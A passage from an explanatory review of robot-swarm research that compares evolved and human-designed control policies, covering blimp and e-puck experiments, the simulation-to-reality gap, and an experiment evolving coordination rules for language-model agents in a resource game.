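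**Coverage.** The score for spreading out, which Rajbhandari and Sofge call deployment entropy, is the formula introduced earlier, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the robots in square $i$. Moving a robot from a fuller square to an emptier one raises $H$ whenever their counts differ by two or more, because the function $-p\ln p$ is concave. At the maximum, therefore, no two squares differ by more than one. For 20 blimps on 16 squares, this means one blimp in each of twelve squares and two in each of the other four:

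$$H_{\max} = 12 \times \frac{1}{20}\ln 20 + 4 \times \frac{2}{20}\ln 10 \approx 1.797 + 0.921 = 2.718$$

(The resemblance to the number $e$ is a coincidence.) The same argument gives 2.16 for the ten wheeled robots on nine squares.

Entropy, H, is easier to interpret as $e^H$, the number of equally full squares that would give the same value. With blimps, the designed policy's average corresponds to 13.7 squares and the evolved policy's to 12.6, out of a possible 15.2, so the designed policy is ahead by about one square in sixteen. With wheeled agents, the evolved policy reaches 8.1 squares and the designed policy 6.5, out of a possible 8.7.

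Both designed coverage policies tell each robot to move away from its closest neighbours. Rajbhandari and Sofge found this rule harder to write for wheeled robots, which have to turn before they can move in a new direction, than for blimps, which can move in any direction immediately. The blimps also sensed walls as if they were neighbours, so the rule pushed them back from the edge. The wheeled robots' neighbour readings left out the walls, which only a separate proximity sensor could detect, and this may be why the designed policy sent so many of them to the edges. The evolved policy may have done better on the wheeled robots as much because the designed rule was poorly adapted to them as because the evolved policy was good.

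**Wall climbing.** Twenty blimps start on one side of a wall three metres high, and the score is the number on the other side at the end. If none gets across, the score is negative and depends on how far the closest blimp is from the wall. The blimps can cross only by piling up, because of a quirk in how they sense their height. A blimp needs two others beneath it to clear the wall, so the last two presumably can't cross and the maximum score is probably 18.

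Rajbhandari and Sofge tested blimps that sensed either the distance to the nearest neighbour in each of eight directions or the number of neighbours in each direction. The choice made no significant difference to the evolved policies, which averaged 16.70 and 16.72. The designed policy sent each blimp slightly towards the wall and also towards its nearest neighbour, if it sensed distances, or the most crowded direction, if it sensed numbers. This policy did much worse with distances than with numbers, because the blimps tended to form several small groups and leave more of their members behind.

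A person could tune the strength of the pull towards the wall by running the simulator a few dozen times, but Rajbhandari and Sofge don't report tuning it, while the search had 50 generations to adjust everything in the network. With neighbour counts, the evolved policy leads by only 1.4 blimps, and a little tuning of the designed policy might have closed that gap.

**Surrounding a target.** Six blimps have to surround a cylinder. The group's score is minus the largest angle around the cylinder, in radians, that contains no nearby blimp. If no blimp is near the cylinder, there is a penalty for distance. This description comes from *Learning Emergent Behavior in Robot Swarms with NEAT* (Rajbhandari and Sofge, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. The version presented at a robotics conference in December 2024 includes this result but doesn't describe the task.

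Six evenly spaced blimps would leave gaps of $2\pi/6 \approx 1.05$ radians, or 60 degrees, so the best possible score is about −1.05. The designed policy, which sends each blimp towards the target and slightly away from its closest neighbour, left an average largest gap of 71 degrees. The evolved policy left an average largest gap of 127 degrees, wider than the 120-degree gaps that three evenly spaced blimps would leave, and was much less consistent. Rajbhandari and Sofge suggest that tuning the search settings might help, but they did not try this.

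### What the five results support

In their discussion of coverage, Rajbhandari and Sofge write that the evolved behaviour "greatly outperforms" the designed policy. This is true only of the wheeled robots. With the blimps, the designed policy won by about one standard deviation, as they say themselves shortly before. The conference version still has both the "greatly outperforms" claim and the original scores. Their overall conclusion, that evolved policies are comparable to designed ones, fits the results better. They also describe the tasks as simple enough to have a reasonable hand-written solution, and leave a comparison with AutoMoDe, the modular method, to future work.

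The results also concern particular policies. Sixty trials can establish that one evolved network beats one designed rule. Whether evolution generally beats design on the task is a different question, because another search might have produced a better or worse network and another person might have written a different rule. Suppose that search $r$ produces a policy whose true average differs from the method's average by $b_r$, and that each test run adds its own noise $e_{rt}$:

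$$\text{score}_{rt} = \mu + b_r + e_{rt}$$

With $R$ searches and $n$ test runs of each winner, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Rn}$$

Testing one winner 60 times shrinks the second term but not the first. Rajbhandari and Sofge report one winner for each row, so $\sigma_b$ can't be estimated from their standard deviations. The designed policies have the same problem, because each row represents one attempt by the same two researchers.

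### Evolved rules for language-model agents

A recent experiment with written rules shows that the difference between searches can be large. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved a list of rules, which they call a constitution, for six language-model agents in a simple game. All six agents received the same rules and ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The search changed only the rules.

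The agents move around a grid of 36 squares and can see only the squares next to them. One team of three needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. In each of 40 turns, an agent can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns, the game eliminates the agent that has deposited least, so at most two of the six survive and agents have a reason to sabotage each other.

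Kumar and colleagues scored each game with

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

Here $P$ is the average completion of the two projects, $V$ is the share of agents alive at the end, and $C$ is the number of aggressive actions divided by ten, capped at 1. At most a third of the agents can survive, so the highest possible score is $0.5 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.6$.

The search began with rules that told agents to sabotage their opponents and hoard resources. A language model repeatedly rewrote the rules based on their score, productivity and conflict rate. Three populations evolved in parallel for 30 iterations and exchanged their best rule sets every five iterations. The search scored each rule set on two games.

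| Rules | Score (standard deviation) | Average completion | Messages and gifts, share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0.000 (0.000) | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 (0.050) | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus in one attempt | 0.332 (0.030) | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 (0.008) | 91% | 0.9% |

Survival contributes exactly 0.1 to each of the last three scores, and conflict hardly affects them, so almost all of the difference comes from productivity. The first evolved rule requires agents to deposit any resource their team needs as soon as they are carrying it. Another restricts broadcasts to squares with at least two needed resources. Agents with the helpful, harmless and honest rules used most of their actions to send messages, and sometimes announced a delivery when they could have made it instead.

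Kumar and colleagues describe the evolved score as 123% higher than that of the human-designed rules. Those rules are written for the game and tell agents to gather and deposit resources, never to attack or steal, and to share accurate information about where resources are. But they don't say when to deposit, or that whoever deposits least is eliminated. A person who had watched a few games and knew the formula might well have written "deposit first" too. The experiment didn't include such a person, so it shows that precise rules beat vaguer ones in this game, not that evolution beats human design.

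The rules written by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, are a stronger competitor, but this comparison was not equal either. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude had full knowledge of the objective, but the prompt they print describes the projects and the eliminations without giving the formula for $S$ or mentioning a penalty for conflict. In the prompt, an agent can carry one resource at a time, while their specification of the game sets no limit. The most important difference is that Claude wrote its rules once, without seeing any results, whereas the evolutionary search had feedback from about 180 games. The gap between 0.332 and 0.556 therefore combines the benefit of evolution with the benefit of having any feedback. Separating the two would require giving Claude the formula and letting it revise its rules over the same number of games.

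Selection bias is a smaller problem. Two of the ten games behind the evolved rules' score came from the search, which the rules had won by averaging 0.577 in those two games. If all ten games averaged 0.556, the eight fresh ones averaged about 0.551, so the two old games raised the average by only about 0.005. However, Kumar and colleagues give 0.570 as the highest score in the ten games, which conflicts with the 0.577 average because at least one of those two games must have scored 0.577 or more.

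The low standard deviation of 0.008 is also less reassuring than it looks. The environment has a fixed random seed, so if all the games used it, they probably had the same map, and the score measures how the rules perform on that map alone. The standard deviation also doesn't measure how much results vary between searches. Three searches with a single population reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 (given as only 0.18 in an appendix) and 0.536, an average of 0.385 with a standard deviation of 0.14. That is more than 15 times the standard deviation between games with the winning rules. Two searches with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577. This version may be steadier, but two searches are too few to establish that.

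Finally, the description of the game is hard to reconcile with the results. The two projects need 300 units in total, and the specification says an agent gathers one unit per turn. With one agent leaving every ten turns, the agents have $60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180$ turns between them. If every unit counts equally, they could reach at most 60% completion even if they only gathered, yet the reported figure is 91%. Either gathering brings in more than one unit or the program calculates completion in some other way. This may not change the ranking of the rules, but it is a reason to check the code before relying on the exact scores.

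### Finding targets and collecting food

Older comparisons have used stronger designed policies or more searches, but none settles which kind of policy does better. Stonedahl and colleagues ran 30 fitness-guided searches, each with 100 networks, 120 generations and ten simulated runs per network. In total, this took 3.6 million runs of eight minutes each, or about 55 years of simulated time. They repeated this with novelty search. The designed policy was a short program written by undergraduate research assistants. It goes straight ahead if the next half metre is clear, and otherwise turns towards the longest clear view.

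Stonedahl and colleagues took the best network from the final generations of the fitness-guided searches and the best from any generation of the novelty searches. They ran these two networks and the hand-written program 1,000 times each, with a different layout of targets every time. Both networks found significantly more targets than the hand-written program, and the fitness-guided one did slightly better than the one from the novelty searches.

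The targets moved from run to run, but the course was always the same U shape. The hand-written program explored the first half very well but rarely got far around the corner. Stonedahl and colleagues think it very likely that the evolved networks took advantage of the shape, for example by preferring one direction of turn. That would be a legitimate advantage if the robots were always going to search this one building, but the researchers define the task as exploring a region whose shape the robots don't know in advance. Evolving on one course in effect built knowledge of its shape into the networks, and the students didn't try to use that knowledge in their program.

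Ericksen and colleagues chose more demanding competitors for their evolved networks. In their foraging task, robots have 30 minutes to bring 256 seeds to a nest in the middle of an arena ten metres square. One competitor, the Distributed Deterministic Spiral Algorithm (DDSA), sends the robots along interlocking square spirals that people planned in advance. For the other, the Central Place Foraging Algorithm (CPFA), people wrote the behaviours, and a genetic algorithm tunes their parameters to the number of robots and the layout of the seeds. Ericksen and colleagues evolved a separate network for each of nine group sizes and retested each winner in ten trials.

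With eight robots, the evolved policy collected 53.7% as many seeds as the DDSA and 61.9% as many as the CPFA. With thirty, it collected 173.6% as many as the DDSA and 103.2% as many as the CPFA. The DDSA falls behind because its robots get in each other's way at the nest once there are more than about 15 of them. (The results for smaller groups are not entirely clear, since the caption to the paper's graph states that the evolved policy beat the CPFA with four, six and eight robots.)

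The DDSA's design was fixed, while the evolved policy used a new network for each group size. This adaptation to group size may explain some of the evolved policy's large advantage over the DDSA with thirty robots. The CPFA could also be adapted to each group size, and the evolved policy beat it by only about 3%.

In *Learning Swarm Behaviors using Grammatical Evolution and Behavior Trees* (Neupane and Goodrich, 2019), evolved groups outperformed hand-coded ones on all three tasks tested: collecting food, moving heavy objects together and clearing debris from around a nest. The results come from 50 test runs per task. The policies were behaviour trees, which are branching sequences of conditions and actions such as "if carrying food, move towards the hub". The evolutionary search assembled its trees from behaviours that people had written.

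However, the evolved groups also had the advantage of mixing the best policies from the search, while every agent in a hand-coded group ran the same tree. When Neupane and Goodrich gave every agent a copy of the single best evolved policy, the group did worse than a mixed one. They conclude that diversity was essential to the evolved groups' success. A mix of different hand-coded trees might have benefited too, but the experiment didn't include one. The hand-coded foraging tree was also meant to resemble how animals forage, which is not quite the same as collecting as much food as possible. The results are therefore good evidence for mixed groups on these tasks, but weaker evidence for evolution over design.

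### Where each side tends to win

Designed policies have done best where the goal translates almost directly into a movement for each robot. Blimps that should spread out can move away from their neighbours, and blimps that should surround a target can approach it while keeping apart. With a few foraging robots, a planned spiral covers the ground efficiently. Evolved policies have tended to do better where the result depends on how robots obstruct or help one another, as at a crowded nest or in a pile of blimps, or where a robot has to turn before it can move. These effects are difficult to predict from one robot's rule, but they influence the result of every simulated run in the search.

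This pattern is plausible, but it comes from a handful of tasks and nobody predicted it. Counting wins would add little support, because the studies use different scores and most compare a single evolved policy, selected as the best, with a single designed one.

The strength of the designed policy seems to matter at least as much as the type of task. The evolved rules for language-model agents scored more than twice as high as three broad rules that left agents to decide when to deposit. With eight robots, the evolved foraging networks scored far below the CPFA, which combines human design with tuning for each group size, but with thirty they scored slightly above it. In all of these studies, the researchers who ran the search also wrote or chose the designed policy, and they had less reason to spend time improving it. The evolved policies probably won by somewhat more than they would have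 against a designer who knew how policies were scored and had time to work on one. For a task as simple as spreading out blimps, a hand-written rule takes little effort to try and may be the better policy.

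## What happens when evolved and designed policies move from simulation to real robots?

Evolved neural networks have usually lost much more performance on real robots than policies that people wrote or that a computer assembled from human-written parts. Some evolved groups have moved from simulation to real robots successfully, including a fleet of small boats in Lisbon. The size of the loss seems to depend on the policy and the task as well as the simulator.

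### How a search exploits its simulator

Every simulator leaves things out. According to Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, most robot simulators treat bodies and joints as perfectly rigid, use simplified formulas for contact and friction, and ignore the way motors weaken as a battery runs down. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap itself from the performance gap, which is the difference in one policy's results:

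$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$. An error in the simulated friction of walls, for example, widens the reality gap but hardly affects a policy that keeps robots away from walls.

Search tends to widen the performance gap, because a simulator's mistakes can raise a policy's score. Suppose simulated robots slide along a wall when they push against it, while real ones get stuck. A network could earn a high score by driving the robots into the wall and letting them slide round to the target. The search would keep this network as readily as one that steers straight to the target.

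A simple model gives an idea of the effect. Write a candidate's average score in the simulator as $S = R + E$, where $R$ is the score it would get on real robots and $E$ is the simulator's error for that candidate. Suppose that $R$ and $E$ vary independently from candidate to candidate and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_E$. If a candidate scores $s$ points above average in the simulator, its expected lead on real robots is only

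$$s \times \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, half of the lead comes from the simulator's error. New runs in the same simulator correct for a winner's luck but not for this error, because it is the same in every run.

Ligot's doctoral thesis on predicting how swarms will perform treats the reality gap as a form of overfitting, the machine-learning problem where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. In this comparison, the simulator corresponds to the training examples. One consequence is that the policy that performs better in simulation can perform worse on robots. *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) calls this a rank inversion.

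### Human designers, modules and networks on twenty robots

Francesca and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled comparison between automatic methods and human designers for robot swarms. Five doctoral students with about two years' experience in the field each invented a task for twenty e-puck robots, without knowing which design methods the study would compare. Each task had to last two minutes in an arena of 4.91 square metres, and its score could depend only on the robots' positions and orientations. The students could add up to three black or white floor patches, up to five obstacles, and a light on one side of the arena.

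Each student then designed policies for two tasks that colleagues had set. The student could write any program for one task, but for the other could only combine and adjust the ready-made modules of Vanilla, the older of the study's two modular methods. The students could watch the group in the simulator and check its score, but they weren't allowed to try a policy on real robots.

Vanilla has six behaviours: explore, stop, approach the light, move away from the light, approach other robots and move away from other robots. It also has six conditions for switching between behaviours, which depend on the shade of the floor, the number of robots nearby or chance. A policy has at most four states, each running one behaviour. For example, a robot might approach its neighbours until the floor beneath it is black, then stop, and start moving again if the floor becomes grey.

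To find a policy, Vanilla generates random combinations of modules and tests them on one simulated starting arrangement after another. It drops a combination as soon as a statistical test shows that another is significantly better. The search ends when one combination is left or when it has used as many runs as EvoStick.

Francesca and colleagues loaded the policies onto the robots unchanged and ran each one ten times. They scored each run by tracking the robots with an overhead camera. They mixed the methods' runs in random order so that fading batteries would not put one method at a disadvantage. Because the five tasks are scored in different units, they based the overall result on how the methods ranked within each task.

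In the first experiment, Study A, the students did best when they had to use Vanilla's modules. Vanilla's own search did significantly worse, and EvoStick and the students' unrestricted programs did significantly worse still. This surprised the students, who had expected to do better without restrictions.

The table gives the results on real robots for each task, including those from Study B, a later experiment with an improved modular method called Chocolate. The students designed the "constrained" policies using only the modules and the "free" policies without that restriction.

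| Task | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Gather in a white shelter | Constrained and Vanilla ahead of free and EvoStick | Chocolate significantly ahead of constrained, and constrained significantly ahead of Vanilla |
| Form a connected network over the largest area | Constrained and EvoStick ahead, free last | Chocolate and constrained about equal, Vanilla significantly behind |
| Cover the arena but avoid three black circles | All within a few centimetres | Medians within two centimetres |
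| Cover a white square and line the edge of a black circle | EvoStick significantly behind, the others about equal | Chocolate has the best median and is significantly ahead of Vanilla |
| Gather on a black circle | Vanilla slightly ahead of constrained and free, and significantly ahead of EvoStick | Chocolate and Vanilla significantly ahead of constrained |

EvoStick failed most clearly in the task with the square and the circle. Four of its ten runs ended with no robot on the square or none on the edge of the circle, so the formula gave no score. Francesca and colleagues counted these runs as major failures. The overall ranking didn't hold in the network task, where EvoStick did about as well as the constrained students and better than Vanilla, which lost much of its simulated performance.

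EvoStick did badly in the three tasks where robots have to gather on or around small patches, but did about as well as the other methods in the two where they have to spread out. The shelter measures 15 by 60 centimetres, or 900 square centimetres, and twenty e-pucks take up about 770. Robots that try to fit into it will bump into one another, and contact is one of the things simulators model badly. Francesca and colleagues don't link EvoStick's poor results to contact, and five tasks are too few to establish the link, but it fits what later experiments found.

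### What Chocolate's win shows

The constrained students beat Vanilla using the same modules, so Francesca and colleagues concluded that the modules were good enough and that Vanilla's search was the weak part. Vanilla does not refine promising combinations of modules. Chocolate uses the same modules but searches by iterated racing, which means that after each round it generates new combinations similar to the survivors and tests them in the same way.

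In Study B, Chocolate performed significantly better overall than both Vanilla and the constrained students. Like evolution, its search keeps good candidates and varies them. But it arranges behaviours that people wrote, so its win is not evidence that evolved neural networks can beat human designers. Francesca and colleagues left EvoStick out of Study B because it had done so poorly in Study A.

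Study B also shows how much conditions can vary in tests on real robots. Francesca and colleagues retested the old policies because the robots had worn, some of the software had changed and the arena had been rebuilt in a different position. In the shelter task, Vanilla's policy had transferred well from simulation to real robots in Study A, but it showed a significant mismatch in Study B.

The main limitation, as in the blimp study, is that each method produced only one policy per task. The five students all belonged to the same research group and co-wrote the paper, and Francesca and colleagues warn that the results don't extend to swarm experts in general. The ban on robot tests during design applied to everybody, but it removed an obvious way for a person to notice and fix a problem. The study therefore compares people and searches designing policies from simulation alone.

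### Evolved networks against a random walk

A larger study, *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021), tested whether EvoStick had failed because its algorithm is crude. It compared EvoStick with eight other ways of evolving a network: two versions of CMA-ES, two of xNES and four of NEAT. Each method had 200,000 simulated runs per search and produced ten policies for each of five tasks, for a total of 450 evolved networks. The tasks required twenty e-pucks to gather on one of two black areas, travel to an area at the other end of the arena, make foraging trips, enter a shelter, or pass through a gate in the right direction.

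For comparison, Hasselmann and colleagues also tested Chocolate, again with ten policies per task, and a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on. Nobody had optimised the random walk for any task, so a design method that can't beat it has achieved very little.

In simulation, all the evolved networks did significantly better than the random walk and about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On real robots, they did only marginally better than the random walk and significantly worse than Chocolate, and the small differences between the evolutionary methods disappeared. CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT had no relevant advantage over EvoStick in either setting, so other improvements to evolved swarms seem more important than a better search algorithm.

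Each method produced ten policies per task, so these results are unlikely to come from one unlucky search. The networks scored well in simulation, which shows that they had enough runs to learn the tasks there and that the problem arose in the move to real robots.

Hasselmann and colleagues suggest two physical causes. First, simulated robots slip past each other and along walls, while real ones get stuck more easily, so the real groups formed clusters, mostly against the walls. Second, all twenty simulated robots are identical, but real e-pucks differ slightly in their sensors and motors. Robots that moved together in neat circles in simulation followed squashed, irregular paths in the arena. Both problems grew worse as more robots crowded into the same space.

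In all five tasks, robots gather in a small area or pass through one, as they did in the tasks where EvoStick failed in Study A. Crowding may therefore partly explain the near-random performance, and evolved networks might do better in tasks where robots stay apart.

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 policies and their results on real robots from seven earlier studies. They measured the simulator's error for a policy as

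$$\text{error} = \left(\frac{\hat\theta - \theta}{\theta}\right)^2$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the score in simulation and $\theta$ the score on real robots. The median error was almost 26 for evolved networks, 0.1 for modular policies and 0.08 for policies that people had designed. Taking square roots makes these figures easier to interpret. An error of 26 corresponds to a simulated score about six times the real one, while errors of 0.1 and 0.08 mean that the simulator was wrong by about 32% and 28%.

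They also checked how often the simulator used for design correctly predicted which of two policies would do better on robots. Over 43,520 pairs, its predictions were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Each pair came from a single study, and many of the studies set out to examine the reality gap, so the figure might be higher for a more ordinary collection of policies. Even so, better performance in simulation is weak evidence of better performance on robots, especially if one of the policies is an evolved network.

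### The bias-variance explanation

Francesca and colleagues explain why modules transfer better than networks with an idea from statistics, the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose that a model learns from a data set $D$ and then predicts a quantity whose true value is $f(x)$. Its average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[(\hat f_D(x) - f(x))^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}_D[\hat f_D(x)] - f(x)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_D\left(\hat f_D(x)\right)$$

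The first part is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging the predictions over many possible data sets. The second is the variance, which is how much the predictions change from one data set to another. A flexible model can fit almost any pattern, which lowers its bias, but it also fits accidental features of its data, which raises its variance.

This explanation applies to robot swarms only by analogy, with the simulator in place of the data set. A neural network can produce a huge range of behaviours, including ones that work only because of the simulator's quirks. Vanilla and Chocolate are restricted to twelve modules, which gives them more bias but fewer ways to rely on those quirks. The explanation would also account for the students' results, since the restriction to modules seemed to help their policies transfer to real robots.

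Another possible explanation is that the simulator was too crude. Hasselmann and colleagues reply that Chocolate did well with the same simulator and that the random walk scored about the same in simulation as on robots. But the random walk is an easy test for the simulator to pass, because its robots turn away from obstacles instead of pushing against them. It could score the same in both settings even if the simulated friction were badly wrong.

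Ligot and Birattari, in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, tested the rival explanation more directly by replacing the real world with a second simulator. They designed policies in one simulator, A, and ran them in another, B, which was no more complex. EvoStick's policies still performed worse in B. In foraging, for example, they scored far lower, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. A policy can therefore fail to transfer even when the new environment is no more complex than the old one.

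Ligot and Birattari had chosen B by trial and error so that it would reproduce the drops seen on real robots. They therefore repeated the test with many simulators sampled at random around A and got similar results. The finding thus depends less on the choice of B, but they had also adjusted the range of these simulators to match the earlier robot results.

In another experiment from their 2022 study, Ligot and Birattari tested whether a more realistic simulator would solve the problem. Simulator B predicts scores on real robots better than A does, with a median error of 0.26 instead of 1.0 over all 1,021 policies. If A's inaccuracy were the cause, policies designed in B should transfer better. They designed 80 new policies for two tasks, half in each simulator, and tested them on twenty e-pucks. The table shows the average drop as a share of the score in the simulator used for design, with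 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Designed in A | Designed in B |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.37) |
| EvoStick | 0.81 (0.74 to 0.88) | 0.86 (0.80 to 0.92) |

EvoStick lost more than 80% of its score in both cases, so switching to the simulator that made better predictions did not help. This is good evidence that evolved networks adapt to whichever simulator they evolve in. But the two simulators seem to differ only in how much noise they add to sensors and motors. If both let robots slide along walls too easily, networks evolved in either one would get stuck in the real arena, so better modelling of friction might still help.

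The pattern also appears with Mercators, robots about three times as large as e-pucks. Kegeleirs, Birattari and colleagues (2023) used groups of three e-pucks and three Mercators in a preliminary study of transfer between the two types of robot. EvoStick's policies typically failed to reproduce their simulated results on either type, while Chocolate's continued to work satisfactorily. However, EvoStick's policies did better on real Mercators than on real e-pucks, although in simulation they did better on e-pucks. The performance gap therefore depends on the robot as well as the design method.

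Kegeleirs and colleagues also took policies designed for one type of robot and ran them on the other, still in simulation. EvoStick outperformed Chocolate on the original robots but did worse than Chocolate after the switch. Because this rank inversion occurred entirely in simulation, it is again more consistent with overfitting than with a lack of detail in the simulator.

### Small design space or good modules?

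Another objection is that Chocolate may succeed because of what its modules contain rather than how few there are. All of its behaviours except "stop" include obstacle avoidance, written by people who knew the robot. A policy built from them will normally steer away from walls and other robots, which helps if real robots get stuck when they touch. The constrained students also had this built-in obstacle avoidance, while the free students had to program their own within four hours.

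If the bias-variance explanation is right, any sufficiently tight restriction should help, even one that adds no human knowledge. Hasselmann and colleagues' study accidentally tests this, because its networks differ greatly in size. The single-layer networks evolved with CMA-ES and xNES have 25 inputs and two outputs, and so 50 weights, while the versions with a hidden layer have about 350. If the number of weights were decisive, the smaller networks should have transferred better, but the study found no such advantage. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since both kinds did little better than a random walk, which left little room for a difference to appear.

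A clearer test would compare Chocolate with an equally small set of modules that lack obstacle avoidance, or give evolved networks a hand-written routine that takes over near obstacles. Both factors probably matter. The simulator-only experiments show that networks adapt closely to their training conditions, and the jams against the walls suggest that the modules also help keep robots from getting stuck.

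### Evolved boats that worked on open water

Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2016) provide the strongest evidence that evolved group behaviour can transfer to real robots. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, they built ten boats, each 60 centimetres long and costing about €300. Each boat broadcast its GPS position to the others every second. Each boat's policy was a neural network whose inputs included the distance to the nearest boat in each of four directions.

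Duarte and colleagues evolved the networks with NEAT, using its default settings, in a simple two-dimensional simulator. They measured how a real boat moved at different motor speeds and matched the simulated movement to it, without modelling the physics of water. They ran ten searches for each of four tasks and kept the best three networks. They tested these with eight boats in a partly enclosed stretch of water in Lisbon, where the wind reached 40 kilometres an hour and the boats drifted twice as fast as in the simulator.

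- **Homing.** The boats had to travel to a series of points without colliding. All three networks performed about as well as in simulation.
- **Dispersion.** Each boat had to stay 20 metres from its nearest neighbour. The average error was about one metre in simulation and two metres for the best network on the water. The other two networks did considerably worse.
- **Clustering.** Boats that started far apart had to form a single group. One network did better than in simulation, one did worse and one did about the same.
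- **Monitoring.** The boats had to keep patrolling an area of 10,000 square metres. Duarte and colleagues tested only the best network, and it covered significantly more of the area than in simulation.

In the simulated dispersion task, the boats held their positions by moving in small, slow circles. The real boats made larger circles and drifted out of place because, as often happens, they didn't move exactly as the simulator predicted. The good monitoring result also came from an inaccuracy in the simulator, since some of the real boats were faster than the simulated ones and could cover more water.

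NEAT may have succeeded with boats but not with e-pucks because the boats evolved under a wider range of conditions. Between trials, Duarte and colleagues varied the number of boats from five to ten, the currents, and properties such as the boats' top motor speed. Hasselmann and colleagues always simulated twenty identical e-pucks. Adding noise in training can't fully explain the difference, because Hasselmann and colleagues also did this, and varied the robots' starting positions.

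Space probably mattered too. Duarte and colleagues multiplied every fitness score by a safety factor based on $d$, the smallest distance in metres between any two boats during the run:

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\min(3, d)}{3}$$

A group kept its full score if no two boats came within three metres of each other, but only a tenth of it if two boats touched. Selection therefore favoured networks that avoided contact. Boats could form a "cluster" while staying up to seven metres apart. The evolved e-pucks had no such penalty and often had to crowd into a small space, where errors in the simulated friction could harm performance most.

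The comparison has limits. Duarte and colleagues selected the three best of ten networks, while Hasselmann and colleagues tested all ten. The boat experiments included neither a designed policy nor a random walk. A person could probably write a decent rule for homing, such as "steer towards the point and away from any boat that comes close". The boat experiments show that evolved policies can work outside a laboratory, but not that they work better there than designed ones.

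### Does newer work change the picture?

Neural networks trained in simulation have since succeeded on real machines. Aljalbout and colleagues describe four-legged robots that walk over difficult ground and drones that beat human champions in races. One reason is that modern simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel. Another is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties during training so that a policy can't depend on one exact setting.

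These results suggest that neural networks can work outside their simulator. They also suggest amending the bias-variance explanation, because in statistics, more varied data can reduce variance without making the model simpler. Training a network across many versions of a simulator may do the same for a robot's controller, so building the controller from a small set of modules may not be the only remedy.

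But these successes involve individual walking robots, drones and robot arms, not groups that evolved to raise a shared score. A single drone does not have to move through a crowd of other drones running the same policy. Writing about swarms in 2023, Kuckling still considered the reality gap a major challenge. He also doubted that more accurate simulators would solve it, because no simulator can match reality exactly and a detailed simulation of thousands of robots would need too much computing power.

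Swarm researchers have also proposed stopping the search early. Up to a point, more searching improves a policy both in simulation and on robots, but after that it can raise the simulated score while lowering the real one. *Complexity Measures* calls this effect "overdesign" and attributes it to the reality gap. Hasselmann and colleagues say that early stopping looks promising for evolved swarms but needs more research. Researchers have also proposed running some candidates on real robots during the search and using the results to avoid policies whose simulated scores are likely to be misleading. This should catch problems sooner, but it loses much of the speed and convenience of searching in simulation.

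Comparing policies in a second simulator takes less effort than testing them on robots. In Ligot and Birattari's data, simulator B correctly predicted which of two policies would do better on robots in 67% of pairs from different families, such as an evolved network and a modular policy. The figure was 51% for simulator A, in which the policies had been designed. When both policies came from the same family, each simulator was right less than half the time. A second simulator can therefore help a team choose between design methods, but a team with two promising evolved networks still needs to run them on robots to find out which is better.

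## Does an evolved group still work when the group or its surroundings change?

An evolved group can cope well with one change and badly with another. In one set of simulations, four robots guided by cameras explored as much of a corridor when their images had 10% noise as when the images were clear. Robots using the same policy in a different building missed about a third of the space, even with clear images. At least five changes are worth testing separately: noisier sensors, a new layout, more or fewer robots, robots that fail, and team-mates that run a different policy.

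### Four camera-guided robots in a corridor

In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, Díez and Aznar tested the effects of noise, layout and group size. Each robot compresses its camera image to 32 numbers, and a small neural network uses them to choose whether to drive forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The robots have no memory and don't communicate.

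The network first learned from labelled images which command suited each view. Two evolutionary methods, CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method (CEM), then adjusted its 3,704 parameters for a group of four robots. CEM draws 32 networks from a normal distribution and centres the next distribution on the best nine, without tracking which weights vary together. At each step, a robot earned 5 points for driving forward and 0.5 for turning, and lost 1 for stopping and 10 for a collision. Fitness was the group's total score.

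For comparison, Díez and Aznar used a classic reactive rule that steers a robot away from whatever its laser scanner detects. They describe no training for this rule, so it counts as a designed policy. Robots using it also have a better sensor, which measures distances accurately in every direction, so the comparison can't separate the effect of evolution from that of the hardware.

Each policy ran in simulation 100 times per condition, for about 28 simulated minutes per run. In the original corridor, the laser rule reached an average of 20.9 of the 22 sectors, the CEM policy 20.4 and the CMA-ES policy 19.4. The difference between the laser rule and the CEM policy was not statistically significant. Each evolved policy was the best of three searches with different settings, so these results apply to two particular networks rather than to CEM and CMA-ES in general.

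### Noise, and a way to measure robustness

Noise can break a policy by making a clear path look like an obstacle, or the reverse. A simple measure of the damage is the share of its score that a policy keeps:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{average score under the change}}{\text{average score in training conditions}}$$

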